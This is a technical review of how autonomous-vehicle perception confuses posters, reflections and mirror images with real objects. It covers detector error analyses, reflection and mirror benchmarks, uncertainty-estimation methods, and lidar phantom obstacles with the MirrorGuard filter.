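They then examined this Faster R-CNN's false positives on the standard test, at a setting that produced 0.3 false positives per image. They grouped example errors by eye and found that clothes, depictions and reflections were the main sources of confusion with real pedestrians. About three quarters of the false positives were less than 80 pixels tall.

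Braun and colleagues divided the false positives into localisation errors, which touch a labelled person or ignore region, and background errors, which touch neither. Localisation errors include second boxes around a person the detector has already found and badly placed boxes near people or ignore regions. Background errors are depictions and reflections, other objects under 80 pixels tall, and other larger objects. They repeated this division at thresholds that gave from 6 down to 0.004 false positives per image (FPPI).

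At 6 false positives per image (FPPI), localisation errors made up about 60 per cent of all false positives. At 0.004 FPPI, they made up about 40 per cent, which leaves about 60 per cent for background errors. The share due to depictions and reflections rose as the detector became stricter, as did the share due to larger background objects. Braun and colleagues chart the share due to depictions and reflections but don't state it in the text. At 0.004 FPPI, it can't exceed about 60 per cent, the share for all background errors.

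A stricter threshold can only remove detections, so the share of false positives that fall on depictions and reflections can rise even as their number falls. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 false positives at a lenient setting, 50 of them on posters. At a strict setting it makes 100, 20 of them on posters. The posters' share has risen from 5 to 20 per cent, while their number has more than halved. The finding means that false detections on depictions and reflections tend to have high confidence scores, so raising the threshold removes them more slowly than other errors. A developer who relies on the threshold alone will lose detections of real pedestrians before removing all the false detections on posters.

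The shares at the strict end are based on few errors. The test set contains about 12,000 images, roughly 30 per cent of the 40,219 daytime images, so an FPPI of 0.004 amounts to roughly 50 false positives. A single error therefore changes a share by about two percentage points. The direction of the trend seems more reliable than any single value.

The earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues found different results. They tested Checkerboards, then the best detector on the Caltech benchmark, on 4,024 images from video of Los Angeles streets. Checkerboards applied decision trees to hand-designed image features. At 0.1 false positives per image (FPPI), it produced 402 false positives and missed 148 people, and the researchers sorted all of these errors by hand.

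The false positives fell into eleven categories. The most common were background errors, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights mistaken for people. Most localisation errors were double detections of one person. A third group came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels, mainly missing ignore regions. Most of the people missed were small or partly hidden, and cyclists and people seen from the side also tended to get low scores.

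Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much removing each type of error would help. Removing localisation errors helped most at strict settings, while removing background errors helped most at lenient ones. So Checkerboards' most confident errors were often badly placed boxes around real people, whereas Faster R-CNN's were increasingly posters, reflections and other large objects. Newer detectors had plausibly stopped mistaking leaves for people but still mistook objects that do look like people. But the two studies used different cities and labels, and Caltech's boxes were misaligned, which would have inflated the localisation errors measured on it.

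Both analyses are now dated, and newer ones of the same kind are hard to find. Feifel and colleagues' paper appeared online in November 2025 but carries a 2022 copyright notice. It covers 44 detectors, produced by training four network designs eleven times each. Feifel and colleagues sort false positives by their relation to the nearest pedestrian. In a scale error, the box is centred on a person but has the wrong size. In a localisation error, the box overlaps a person in some other way. All other false positives are ghost detections. They propose counting ghost detections per image, arguing that a detection in an empty part of the scene disrupts driving more than a second box around a real person.

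This measure is closer to what a planner needs, but it counts posters and litter bins together. It may also leave out the posters, since CityPersons marks them as ignore regions.

### Real or reflected

*Towards Reflected Object Detection* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for telling reflections from real objects. Its dataset, RODD, has 21,059 images of ten kinds of everyday object, such as chairs, cups, keyboards and carrots. Each bounding box has two labels, one for the object's class and one for whether it is real or reflected. The images come from the web and from photographs taken in homes, offices and public spaces.

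The test used five existing detectors, each with an added output for the second label (real or reflected) and all outputs trained together. The scores are average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The best detector, based on YOLOv10, scored 0.766 for the class alone and 0.789 for real or reflected alone. When both had to be right, it scored 0.585, and the other four scored between 0.497 and 0.583. Errors occurred where a reflection was dark or had little texture, or where the background in the mirror resembled the real background.

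Wu and colleagues mention autonomous driving as an application, but RODD contains no vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs. Their results show that a detector can learn to distinguish reflected objects from real ones fairly well using single images of indoor scenes. Shop windows could be harder, because a faint reflection overlaps the goods behind the glass.

### Mirrors as a test of reasoning

Later tests examine what a model concludes from a reflection. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA-Bench, which has 1,011 images from 525 scenes and 14,140 questions. Each image has a depth map, which gives a measured distance for each pixel. The questions cover, for example, whether an object is visible directly or only in a mirror, where a reflected object actually is, and whether moving in some direction risks a collision.

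The best of the ten vision-language models tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40.1 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 30.4 per cent. Guessing would score 14.1 per cent. People who answered a sample of the questions scored 85.0 per cent from the colour images alone and 90.7 per cent with the depth maps. On collision risk, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 60.0 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for people and 33.3 per cent for guessing.

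Adding the depth map to the colour image cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on collision risk from 52.6 to 36.0 per cent. The published percentages fit a set of 175 collision questions, which would mean a drop from 92 correct answers to 63. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's reliance on false distances inside the mirrors. That is probably part of the explanation, but outlining the mirror instead, which adds no distances, also lowered accuracy, to 45.7 per cent. Some of the loss may therefore come from giving this model any extra input. The depth map did improve its accuracy on whether an object was within reach, from 57.2 to 61.4 per cent.

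MIRA-Bench includes vehicle side mirrors and the convex mirrors at blind corners, but it is not a driving benchmark. It is easier than a street in some ways, because the main test marked the mirror regions for the models and the team excluded images in which a reflection fills the whole view. Even people can't tell these from real scenes. But every image had to contain many objects both inside and outside the mirror, which may make the scenes more cluttered than a typical shopfront.

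*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how mirrors affect a robot's actions, rather than a model's answers to questions. The study put mirrors beside or beneath objects that a robot arm had to handle. In simulation, it ran five robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, on eight tabletop tasks. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 60.8 to 72.5 per cent of attempts. Averaged over three mirror arrangements, success fell by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that moved the robot through software tools, had the smallest drop, but it made only 40 attempts per arrangement, and the 95 per cent interval for its drop is 1.7 to 20.0 points.

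A mirror is also a solid panel that the arm can hit, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks for two of the policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 120 matched pairs of trials with two panels on the table, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 25 pairs and only with the plain panels in 2. For the other policy, the counts were 42 and 3. Between 50 and 88 per cent of the failures specific to mirrors happened without any recorded contact with a panel, so collisions can't account for all of them. On physical robots, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, also fell, from 77.5 per cent to 52.5 per cent with an upright mirror and to 27.5 per cent on a mirrored table.

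Most road benchmarks lack a comparison of the same scene with and without a reflection. If a detector does badly on images of shop windows, the cause may be the reflection, or the crowd and poor light that go with it. Testing the detector on both versions of the scene separates these causes. A driving simulator could produce the two versions by rendering the scene once with a glass front and once with a matt wall.

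Liu and colleagues point to HallusionBench and IllusionVQA for visual illusions more generally, which test models with questions about images. Like the illusion photographs used to test depth estimation, these provide evidence about how models interpret pictures rather than how cars behave.

### Tests on the road

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how well several detectors recognise a stop sign in simulated drives and in recordings from a real vehicle. They varied fog, sunlight and objects that hide part of the sign. Poor light, for instance from fog or a low sun, harmed recognition most. The test contains no posters, reflections or look-alikes, but its pass rule would also work for them. To pass, the detectors' average confidence must reach a set level while the sign is still farther away than the stopping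 distance. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, that distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, so detectors whose average confidence first reaches the set level at 40 metres would pass on a dry road but fail on a wet one.

SearchAD, a 2026 collection of rare objects in driving images, contains statues and misleading signs. Its published results measure how well a model finds images of these objects in an archive, not how often a detector misidentifies the objects on the road.

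| Test | Scenes | Input | Relevant measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech error sorting (2016) | Driving | Single images | Kinds of false positive and miss |
| EuroCity Persons error analysis (2018) | Driving | Single images | Share of false positives on depictions and reflections |
| RODD (2024) | Household objects | Single images | Real or reflected |
| SearchAD (2026) | Driving | Single images | Search for rare objects |
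| MIRA-Bench (2026) | Indoor and outdoor mirrors | Single images with depth | Answers about reflected scenes |
| RoboDojo-Mirror, the robot test (2026) | Tabletops | Continuous control | Success with and without mirrors |
| Stop-sign test (2026) | Driving, mostly simulated | Video | Recognition before the stopping distance |

The tests that best isolate reflections don't involve driving, and the driving test that counts depictions and reflections dates from 2018. A team that wants to know how often its own vehicle's detector is now fooled will probably have to measure it.

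### Test sets made of known failures

The quickest way to collect difficult images is to save the ones a detector gets wrong. This set is useful for fixing the detector but gives a misleading error rate. Suppose 1,000 posters line a city's streets, and the detector mistakes 100 of them for people. Its error rate on the city's posters is 10 per cent, but it would be 100 per cent on a test set made up of only those 100 posters.

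A test set made up of one detector's failures also distorts comparisons between detectors. Detector B also mistakes 100 of the 1,000 posters, but only 30 of them are among A's failures. B therefore has an error rate of 30 per cent on the test set and looks far better than A, though the two make the same number of mistakes on the full 1,000. The orange minivans that VGG16 took for snowplows may be an example. They were found by searching for one network's mistakes, so the newer network's better result on the same images is weak evidence that it makes fewer mistakes overall.

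RODD and MIRA-Bench avoid that bias because their images were chosen by content, without using a detector. They give an error rate for scenes that contain a mirror or a poster, and converting it to a rate per hour requires an estimate of how often such scenes occur. If a detector mistakes 20 per cent of posters for people, and one poster appears in every 500 images of recorded driving, posters contribute 0.2 / 500 = 0.0004 to the FPPI. At 10 images a second, that is about 14 false detections an hour. Both the error rate and the frequency of posters have to come from samples selected without a detector. Rare cases need large samples, which is a question for the final risk assessment.

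### What a single image leaves out

Nearly all these benchmarks score each image separately. EuroCity Persons keeps one image in 80 from a camera that records 20 a second, so consecutive test images are four seconds apart. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 40 metres in that time and may have passed the poster that fooled the detector. Such a test can't show whether the error would have disappeared half a second later, as the viewpoint changed.

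Annotators can use more evidence than the detector gets. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the Caltech labels, their annotators could watch the full video to decide whether a person was present. When they compared detectors with people, the people saw single images in random order, as the detectors did. The best detectors still made about ten times as many errors as people at a setting where both found about 95 per cent of pedestrians, so most of the gap in 2016 had nothing to do with motion.

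Access to motion also doesn't guarantee that a system uses it. The robot policies received new camera images throughout each task, and some still reached for reflections. The only way to find out whether a system uses motion is to test it on continuous recordings and count objects as well as detections. For each poster or shop window, the useful results are whether the vehicle ever reported a person there, for how long, and whether it dropped the report before it had to begin braking.

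## Estimating uncertainty while driving

Unlike developers with a labelled test set, a vehicle on the road cannot look up which of its detections are wrong, so it has to judge from its own computations which ones are doubtful. It can check how often detections with similar scores have been right, whether several models agree, and whether the object resembles anything in the training data. These checks catch different errors, but a convincing poster can pass all of them.

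### Whether the scores mean what they seem to

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the observed share of correct answers. If a detector gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.9, about 900 of those answers should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were right:

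ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a detector gives 600 objects an average score of 0.95 and gets 540 right, and gives another 400 an average score of 0.60 and gets 200 right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The choice of bins matters, because a model can look better calibrated than it is if all its scores fall into one bin. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, a study of medical images, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using 20 bins with equal numbers of pixels.

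Temperature scaling improves calibration with little computation. It divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step, and developers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled images. For the clock tower in the earlier example, dividing by 2 lowers the output for "tram" from 0.54 to 0.45 and leaves "building" at 0.37, so the vehicle still classifies the tower as a tram, but with less confidence.

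Calibration describes groups of answers. If a detector scores 1,000 figures at 0.98 and 980 of them are real pedestrians, it is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if the other 20 are all posters.

### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. The usual kind, a *deep ensemble*, consists of copies of one network that start from different random weights and receive the training images in different random batches. The vehicle averages their outputs. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for estimating uncertainty, uses ten copies in its benchmark. The copies' outputs tend to be similar on familiar images and can differ on unfamiliar ones, where training has not determined what the output should be.

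Dropout sampling gets several answers from one network. During training, dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. Developers normally disable it afterwards, but if they leave it on, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer.

Ten copies need about ten times the training, memory and computing of one network. Dropout sampling needs only one training run and one stored network, but still needs several passes per image. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten passes in a row take 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Running the passes in parallel avoids the delay but requires more hardware. A shallow ensemble needs fewer resources than full copies because it shares most of the network and duplicates only the output layers.

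### Entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −sum over classes of p × log₂(p)

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, and it measures the total uncertainty. Entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. The clock tower's outputs of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09 give 1.32 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

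Some of that doubt may come from disagreement between the members. The mutual information between the prediction and the model measures this part:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members

In an ensemble, mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member to trust. Researchers usually treat it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They treat the average entropy of the members' predictions as the aleatoric part, which comes from the observation.

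In the hypothetical cases below, a two-member ensemble decides whether a figure is a person. The first two columns of numbers give each member's probability for "person", and the remaining columns are in bits.

| Figure | Member A | Member B | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant blur | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
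| Poster of a person | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Both members are undecided about the blur, so their average prediction is 0.50, with 1 bit of entropy and no disagreement. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training on similar blurs would not remove it. The average and entropy are the same for the unfamiliar object, but the two members are almost certain of opposite answers. About 0.92 bits of that uncertainty are epistemic, and labelled examples of such objects could reduce it. A planner that receives only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

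The ensemble's estimated uncertainty for the poster is almost zero, even though its prediction is wrong. Adding eight more members would probably not help if they were trained on the same labels.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data. One common method uses the features of an image, which are the numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it. For each class, developers store the average features, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features z is

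d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the class average. The method needs only one pass through the network and a short calculation. It can flag a strange vehicle even when the classifier assigns its label high confidence. However, a network sometimes gives an unfamiliar object nearly the same features as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse.

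Distance can also miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemical measurements of white wines, then tried to recognise red wines as unfamiliar. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar example above a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.98, but this fell to 0.54 when they compared red and white wines that lay equally far from the training data. A classifier trained to separate the two kinds still scored 0.95 in that comparison.

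Other monitors track gradual changes in the surroundings instead of assessing single objects. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist compared the statistics of training and test images from a driving dataset, class by class. Such a comparison might show that barriers in a new city look different from those in the training data, but it can't show whether the barrier ahead is a look-alike. Their version was also too slow to run while driving.

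### Reporting several labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. Developers choose how often the set should contain the correct label, for example 90 per cent of the time. They run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on and, for each object, subtract the probability it gave the correct label from 1. With 99 objects, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest value, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.

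If the cutoff is 0.70, the vehicle keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.30. For the clock tower, the resulting set is "tram or building", which contains the correct answer. The calculation takes almost no time and works with any classifier.

The 90 per cent guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only on average and only if the new objects come from the same mix as the labelled ones. That condition may fail in a new city. Even if it holds, the sets can be wrong for every poster if posters are rare enough. A separate guarantee for posters would require labelled posters.

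### A test with truly ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets are poorly suited to testing whether these methods detect ambiguity. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, examined the 300 images with the highest entropy in MNIST's test set of 10,000 handwritten digits and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. The others were malformed or were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

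They therefore generated ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a point on a two-dimensional map and reconstruct the image from that point. The training pushed the two classes into separate clusters, and the researchers generated images from points in the gap between them. Another part of the network estimated the probability of each class, and they kept an image for the test set only if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25. They produced 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images of digits, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

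Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 methods on four network designs, with five training runs each. The table shows the AUROC for separating difficult images from ordinary ones, first for the digit networks and then for the clothing networks. "Wrong kind" means clothing shown to a digit network, or the reverse.

| Method | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
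| Entropy, dropout sampling | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Mutual information, dropout sampling | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Entropy, ensemble of 20 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of 20 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

Entropy from one network detected ambiguous images about as well as entropy from twenty. Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting the wrong kind of image, but it tended to rate ambiguous images as more familiar than ordinary ones, so it scored below 0.5 on them. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several methods. Entropy and Mahalanobis distance seem a sensible pair for a vehicle because both can use the same pass through the network.

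The percentages may not apply to driving. The images were small and grey, and some of the blends, such as a cross between a shoe and a bag, could not occur in reality. The training data also included ambiguous images so that the ambiguous test images would be familiar, but a road detector may have no such examples to learn from.

### The question missing from the labels

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks without the ambiguous images. For ambiguous clothing, the two most probable classes were the correct pair in 87 per cent of cases when the training data included ambiguous images and 14 per cent when it did not. For digits, the figures were 95 and 32 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Networks trained without ambiguous images were still more uncertain about them than about ordinary images, as measured by entropy, but the two most probable classes were usually not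 the correct pair.

A poster of a person is a harder case because the detector may show no uncertainty. "Person" may even be the correct answer according to its training labels. Entropy measures uncertainty only among the listed classes. Ensemble members agree because they learned the same rule. The poster's features may also be close to those of real pedestrians, so a check based on feature distance may not flag it. If posters are also labeled as people in the data used for calibration or conformal prediction, the mistake counts as a correct prediction under both methods.

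A similar gap affects estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, has no labels recording annotator disagreement. The aleatoric estimate therefore has no recorded ambiguity to match.

Training a detector to give a second output, using the separate label for physical presence suggested earlier, could help with the poster. The detector might then give the poster 0.99 for "looks like a person" and 0.60 for "physically present". The second output has 0.97 bits of entropy, so it would at least signal uncertainty about physical presence, which is what matters for braking.

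### Disagreement on the road

The stop-sign test by Vassilev and colleagues is the most relevant recent driving test of disagreement between detectors, although it contains no look-alikes. Their ensemble combined five detectors of different designs, all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday images. They used the standard deviation of the five scores for "stop sign" as a rough proxy for uncertainty. The test had 972 simulated scenarios in its first part and 1,056 more severe ones in its second.

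Fog and darkness made the detectors disagree more, but the warning could come too late. In one clear-weather run, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average score was almost zero at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres and did not exceed the required 0.75 until the car was within about 13.55 metres. The detectors disagreed most when the car was about 25 to 10 metres away.

In another run, the weather was clear but the sign had altered colours, contrast and texture. From about 44 to 35 metres away, the average score was around 0.65 and the detectors disagreed widely. At 31.55 metres, the average had fallen to about 0.15 and the disagreement had narrowed. The detectors now agreed on a false negative, whereas in the poster case they agreed on a false positive.

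The test's calculation of disagreement adds to the problem because it replaces any score below 0.20 with zero. If all five detectors miss the sign, their standard deviation is exactly zero. A vehicle that relied on this measure would get no warning about an object that none of its detectors reported.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The made-up ensembles separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty neatly, but real ones often don't. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen methods, twelve of which allow the entropy split described above. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these twelve. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by either part gives the same order, so the second part would add no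 information about which images are more uncertain.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They got much better separation by using two different methods, Mahalanobis distance and the output of an ordinary network, instead of splitting one result. The correlation between these two was only 0.15.

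Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a model that considers only two opposite answers possible, much like the ensemble facing the unfamiliar object. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between predictions would call it maximal in this case. Others define it by how many models remain plausible, and would call it close to minimal, since only two do. A third group measures distance from the training data, which can't be determined from the two answers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure.

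Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a high correlation between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty need not be a failure. If a network makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images, both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same images, and accurate estimates should be correlated.

Wizgall, Mucsányi and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from a known random process, so that they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers, its true correlation with aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.42. The estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true uncertainties. When the definition also included the model's systematic error, the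 correlation between the ensemble's estimates was 0.10 higher than the true correlation.

They conclude that the entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least under the first definition. But their models predicted numbers from tables rather than classes from images. Low entanglement didn't guarantee good estimates. Across the 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

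Evidence from images is mixed. Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images, and ensembles generally gave the best separation. They also describe epistemic collapse, in which the outputs of the large networks in an ensemble become increasingly similar until their disagreement disappears. In a vehicle, this could make the estimated uncertainty for an unfamiliar object as low as for the poster. For street scenes, they criticise an earlier benchmark that created ambiguity by swapping labels at random, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce that pattern.

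The two parts therefore seem partly separable, but not reliably enough to identify the cause of uncertainty about a single object. Paplhám and colleagues found that the best method depends on the task, so it makes more sense to choose a measure for each decision than to look for one correct split. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the vehicle doesn't necessarily have to accept it.

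## Separating mirror images from real objects

A single camera image may contain nothing that distinguishes a clean reflection from a real object. Adding lidar does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity, because lidar calculates distance from its pulse's travel time, which does not show whether a mirror changed the pulse's path.

### The folded path

Lidar converts a pulse's travel time into a position as if the pulse had travelled straight out and back. When a mirror deflects the pulse onto an object off to one side, the light returns by the same route. The sensor then records a point along the pulse's original direction, at a distance equal to the length of the path from the sensor to the mirror to the object.

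For a flat mirror, that point is the mirror image of the object:

q′ = q − 2[(q − m) · n] n

Here q is the object's position, m is any point on the mirror, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The dot product gives the object's distance from the mirror's plane, and the formula moves the object through the plane by twice that distance.

Suppose that, seen from above, the sensor is at (0, 0), the mirror lies along the line x = 10 and an object stands at (4, 3), all in metres. With m = (10, 0) and n = (1, 0), the dot product is 4 − 10 = −6, so the copy appears at (4 + 12, 3) = (16, 3), which is √(16² + 3²) = 16.3 metres from the sensor. The pulse travels 10.2 metres to the mirror, which it meets at (10, 1.875), and another 6.1 metres to the object, for the same total of 16.3 metres.

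The formula applies the same reflection to every point of the object, so the copy keeps the object's size and shape but is reversed from left to right. A reflected car becomes a car-sized cluster of returns. The formula doesn't include the sensor's position, so the copy of a parked car stays still while the vehicle drives past. A tracker that discards objects whose positions jump would not discard it. The vehicle's own reflection does move. If the vehicle approaches a mirror head-on at 8 km/h, its reflection approaches from the other side at the same speed, and the gap between them closes at 16 km/h.

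Mirrors can also hide objects, because a deflected pulse never reaches the surface it would otherwise have hit. In outdoor tests for *Invisible but Detected*, reflective sheets removed nearly all lidar returns at distances of 1 to 14 metres. Sometimes the deflected pulse comes back from another surface and fills the gap with returns that look ordinary.

### A car that braked for its own reflection

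Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested how such a copy affects a complete driving system. Their test car, a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted lidar, ran the open-source driving stack Autoware. They drove it past mirrors that reflected the car's own body, so a phantom object appeared in its path.

Autoware's detector labelled the phantom "unknown", with low confidence, when the mirror area was smallest. With larger areas it labelled it a car, with 65 and then 74 per cent confidence. The later modules treated the phantom as an obstacle even when it was labelled "unknown". The phantom also appeared in the occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground into small cells and marks each as free or occupied.

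The team then let the car drive itself at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The car came to a full stop whenever the phantom appeared in its path. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped abruptly before a turn, partway through, or late in the turn. In a separate test, a mirror made a real traffic cone disappear from the occupancy grid, which showed the cone's position as free.

For safety, Yahia and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to study the consequences for other traffic. They inserted a cluster of false points where their measurements predicted one. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. All three mirror arrangements they list ended in a collision. Because the false points were inserted, the collisions show how a driving system responds to a phantom obstacle but not how often one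 would appear on a street.

The road tests used clean, deliberately placed mirrors in dry weather, with one family of lidar. They show that a reflection can stop a car even when every component works as designed, but not how often reflections from shopfronts do so.

Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera, which detected no warm object where the lidar showed a car. Hot weather reduces the contrast this check needs, rain and dirt can cover the lens, and the low resolution makes small or distant mirrors hard to see. They discuss a second check that would flag any lidar object missing from the ordinary camera's image. But at night a camera misses real obstacles that lidar detects, and a simple version of this check would delete them.

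The camera check can also fail with everyday mirrors. Laser light and sunlight follow the same law of reflection, so a camera mounted beside the lidar may detect the reflected car in the same direction. Both sensors would then report a car that isn't there.

### Three properties of a reflected echo

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that removes mirror images from lidar data before the data reaches any detector. The filter uses three physical properties of a reflected echo and no trained model.

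A reflected pulse has to cross the mirror itself, which has edges. For a return at position p, with the sensor at the origin, the straight line to p meets the mirror's plane at the point λp, where

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

If λ is between 0 and 1, the plane lies between the sensor and the return. For the copy at (16, 3), λ = 10/16 = 0.625, and the crossing point is (10, 1.875). If the mirror runs from y = 1.5 to y = 2.5, it contains that point, so the return could be a reflection. A return at (16, 6) crosses the plane at y = 3.75, beyond the mirror's edge, so it must be real. A return at (8, 1.5) has λ = 1.25, so it is in front of the mirror.

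A pulse can't pass through an opaque mirror, hit something behind it and return. So a return that appears beyond the mirror, along a line of sight that crosses it, can't be a direct echo.

The third property is brightness. The pulse bounces off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo loses strength twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo has ρ² of its normal strength, or 64 per cent for a mirror that reflects 80 per cent. The copies in the recordings were much darker, with only 14 to 17 per cent of the brightness of the surroundings at the same range, though this comparison also depends on the angle and on how dark the reflected object is. Even a white car's copy reached only 13.5 per cent.

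### From suspicion to removal

MirrorGuard has to find the mirror before it can apply any of this. In each scan, it removes the ground returns, groups the rest into clusters and picks out large, flat, upright clusters as possible mirrors. It treats a cluster as a suspected copy if the cluster lies behind one of these surfaces and the sensor's lines of sight to it cross that surface.

The filter then checks opacity and darkness over several scans. The main tests need at least four observations, which take about 0.4 seconds at ten scans a second. After confirming a mirrored copy, the filter adds neighbouring returns that belong to the copy to its selection, then deletes the whole selection.

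MirrorGuard holds back returns from the directions that a suspected mirror covers, about 5 per cent of a scan in the real recordings, and passes on the rest immediately. A filter that instead waited four scans before acting would let the first three through unfiltered. In simulated driving, held returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan and the others after 0.13 seconds. The delay could matter if a pedestrian walks between the vehicle and a suspected mirror, because the pedestrian's returns may also be held. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels 3.3 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

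### How well it worked

The main test used nine recordings from the earlier mirror experiments, covering three mirror sizes at three angles. Bouferroum and colleagues labelled individual returns by hand in 224 scans, which contained 21,837 returns from the phantom vehicle. MirrorGuard removed 96.31 per cent of them. Its precision, the share of removed returns that came from a reflection, was 98.30 per cent.

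The filter also deleted 483 of the 22.9 million other returns. That ratio overstates the filter's accuracy, because most of a scan is nowhere near a mirror. But even behind the detected mirrors, where mistakes are most likely, it removed only 48 of 33,906 genuine or unlabelled returns, or 0.14 per cent.

Checking only one of the three properties, whether a line crossed a possible mirror, gave a precision of 58.40 per cent, because many flat surfaces have real objects beyond them. Dropping the opacity check from the full filter lowered precision to 95.6 per cent but did not change recall, the share of phantom returns removed. Without the darkness check, recall fell to 89.2 per cent.

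LMNet, the best of five trained models compared with MirrorGuard, matched it when trained on recordings from the same site and at the same mirror angle, with 98.38 per cent recall and 97.22 per cent precision. Its recall dropped to 50.0 per cent on angles outside the range in its training data. With so few recordings, a network can apparently learn what this mirror looked like at this site instead of what reflections have in common.

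The recordings also show why confidence scores can't separate reflections from real objects. CenterPoint, one of Autoware's detectors, scored the phantom as high as 0.705, while its median score for real objects was 0.70. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, a phantom obstacle overlapped the car's projected path in 41 of 85 scans. MirrorGuard reduced this to one scan. With the filter on, CenterPoint missed 21 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected without it.

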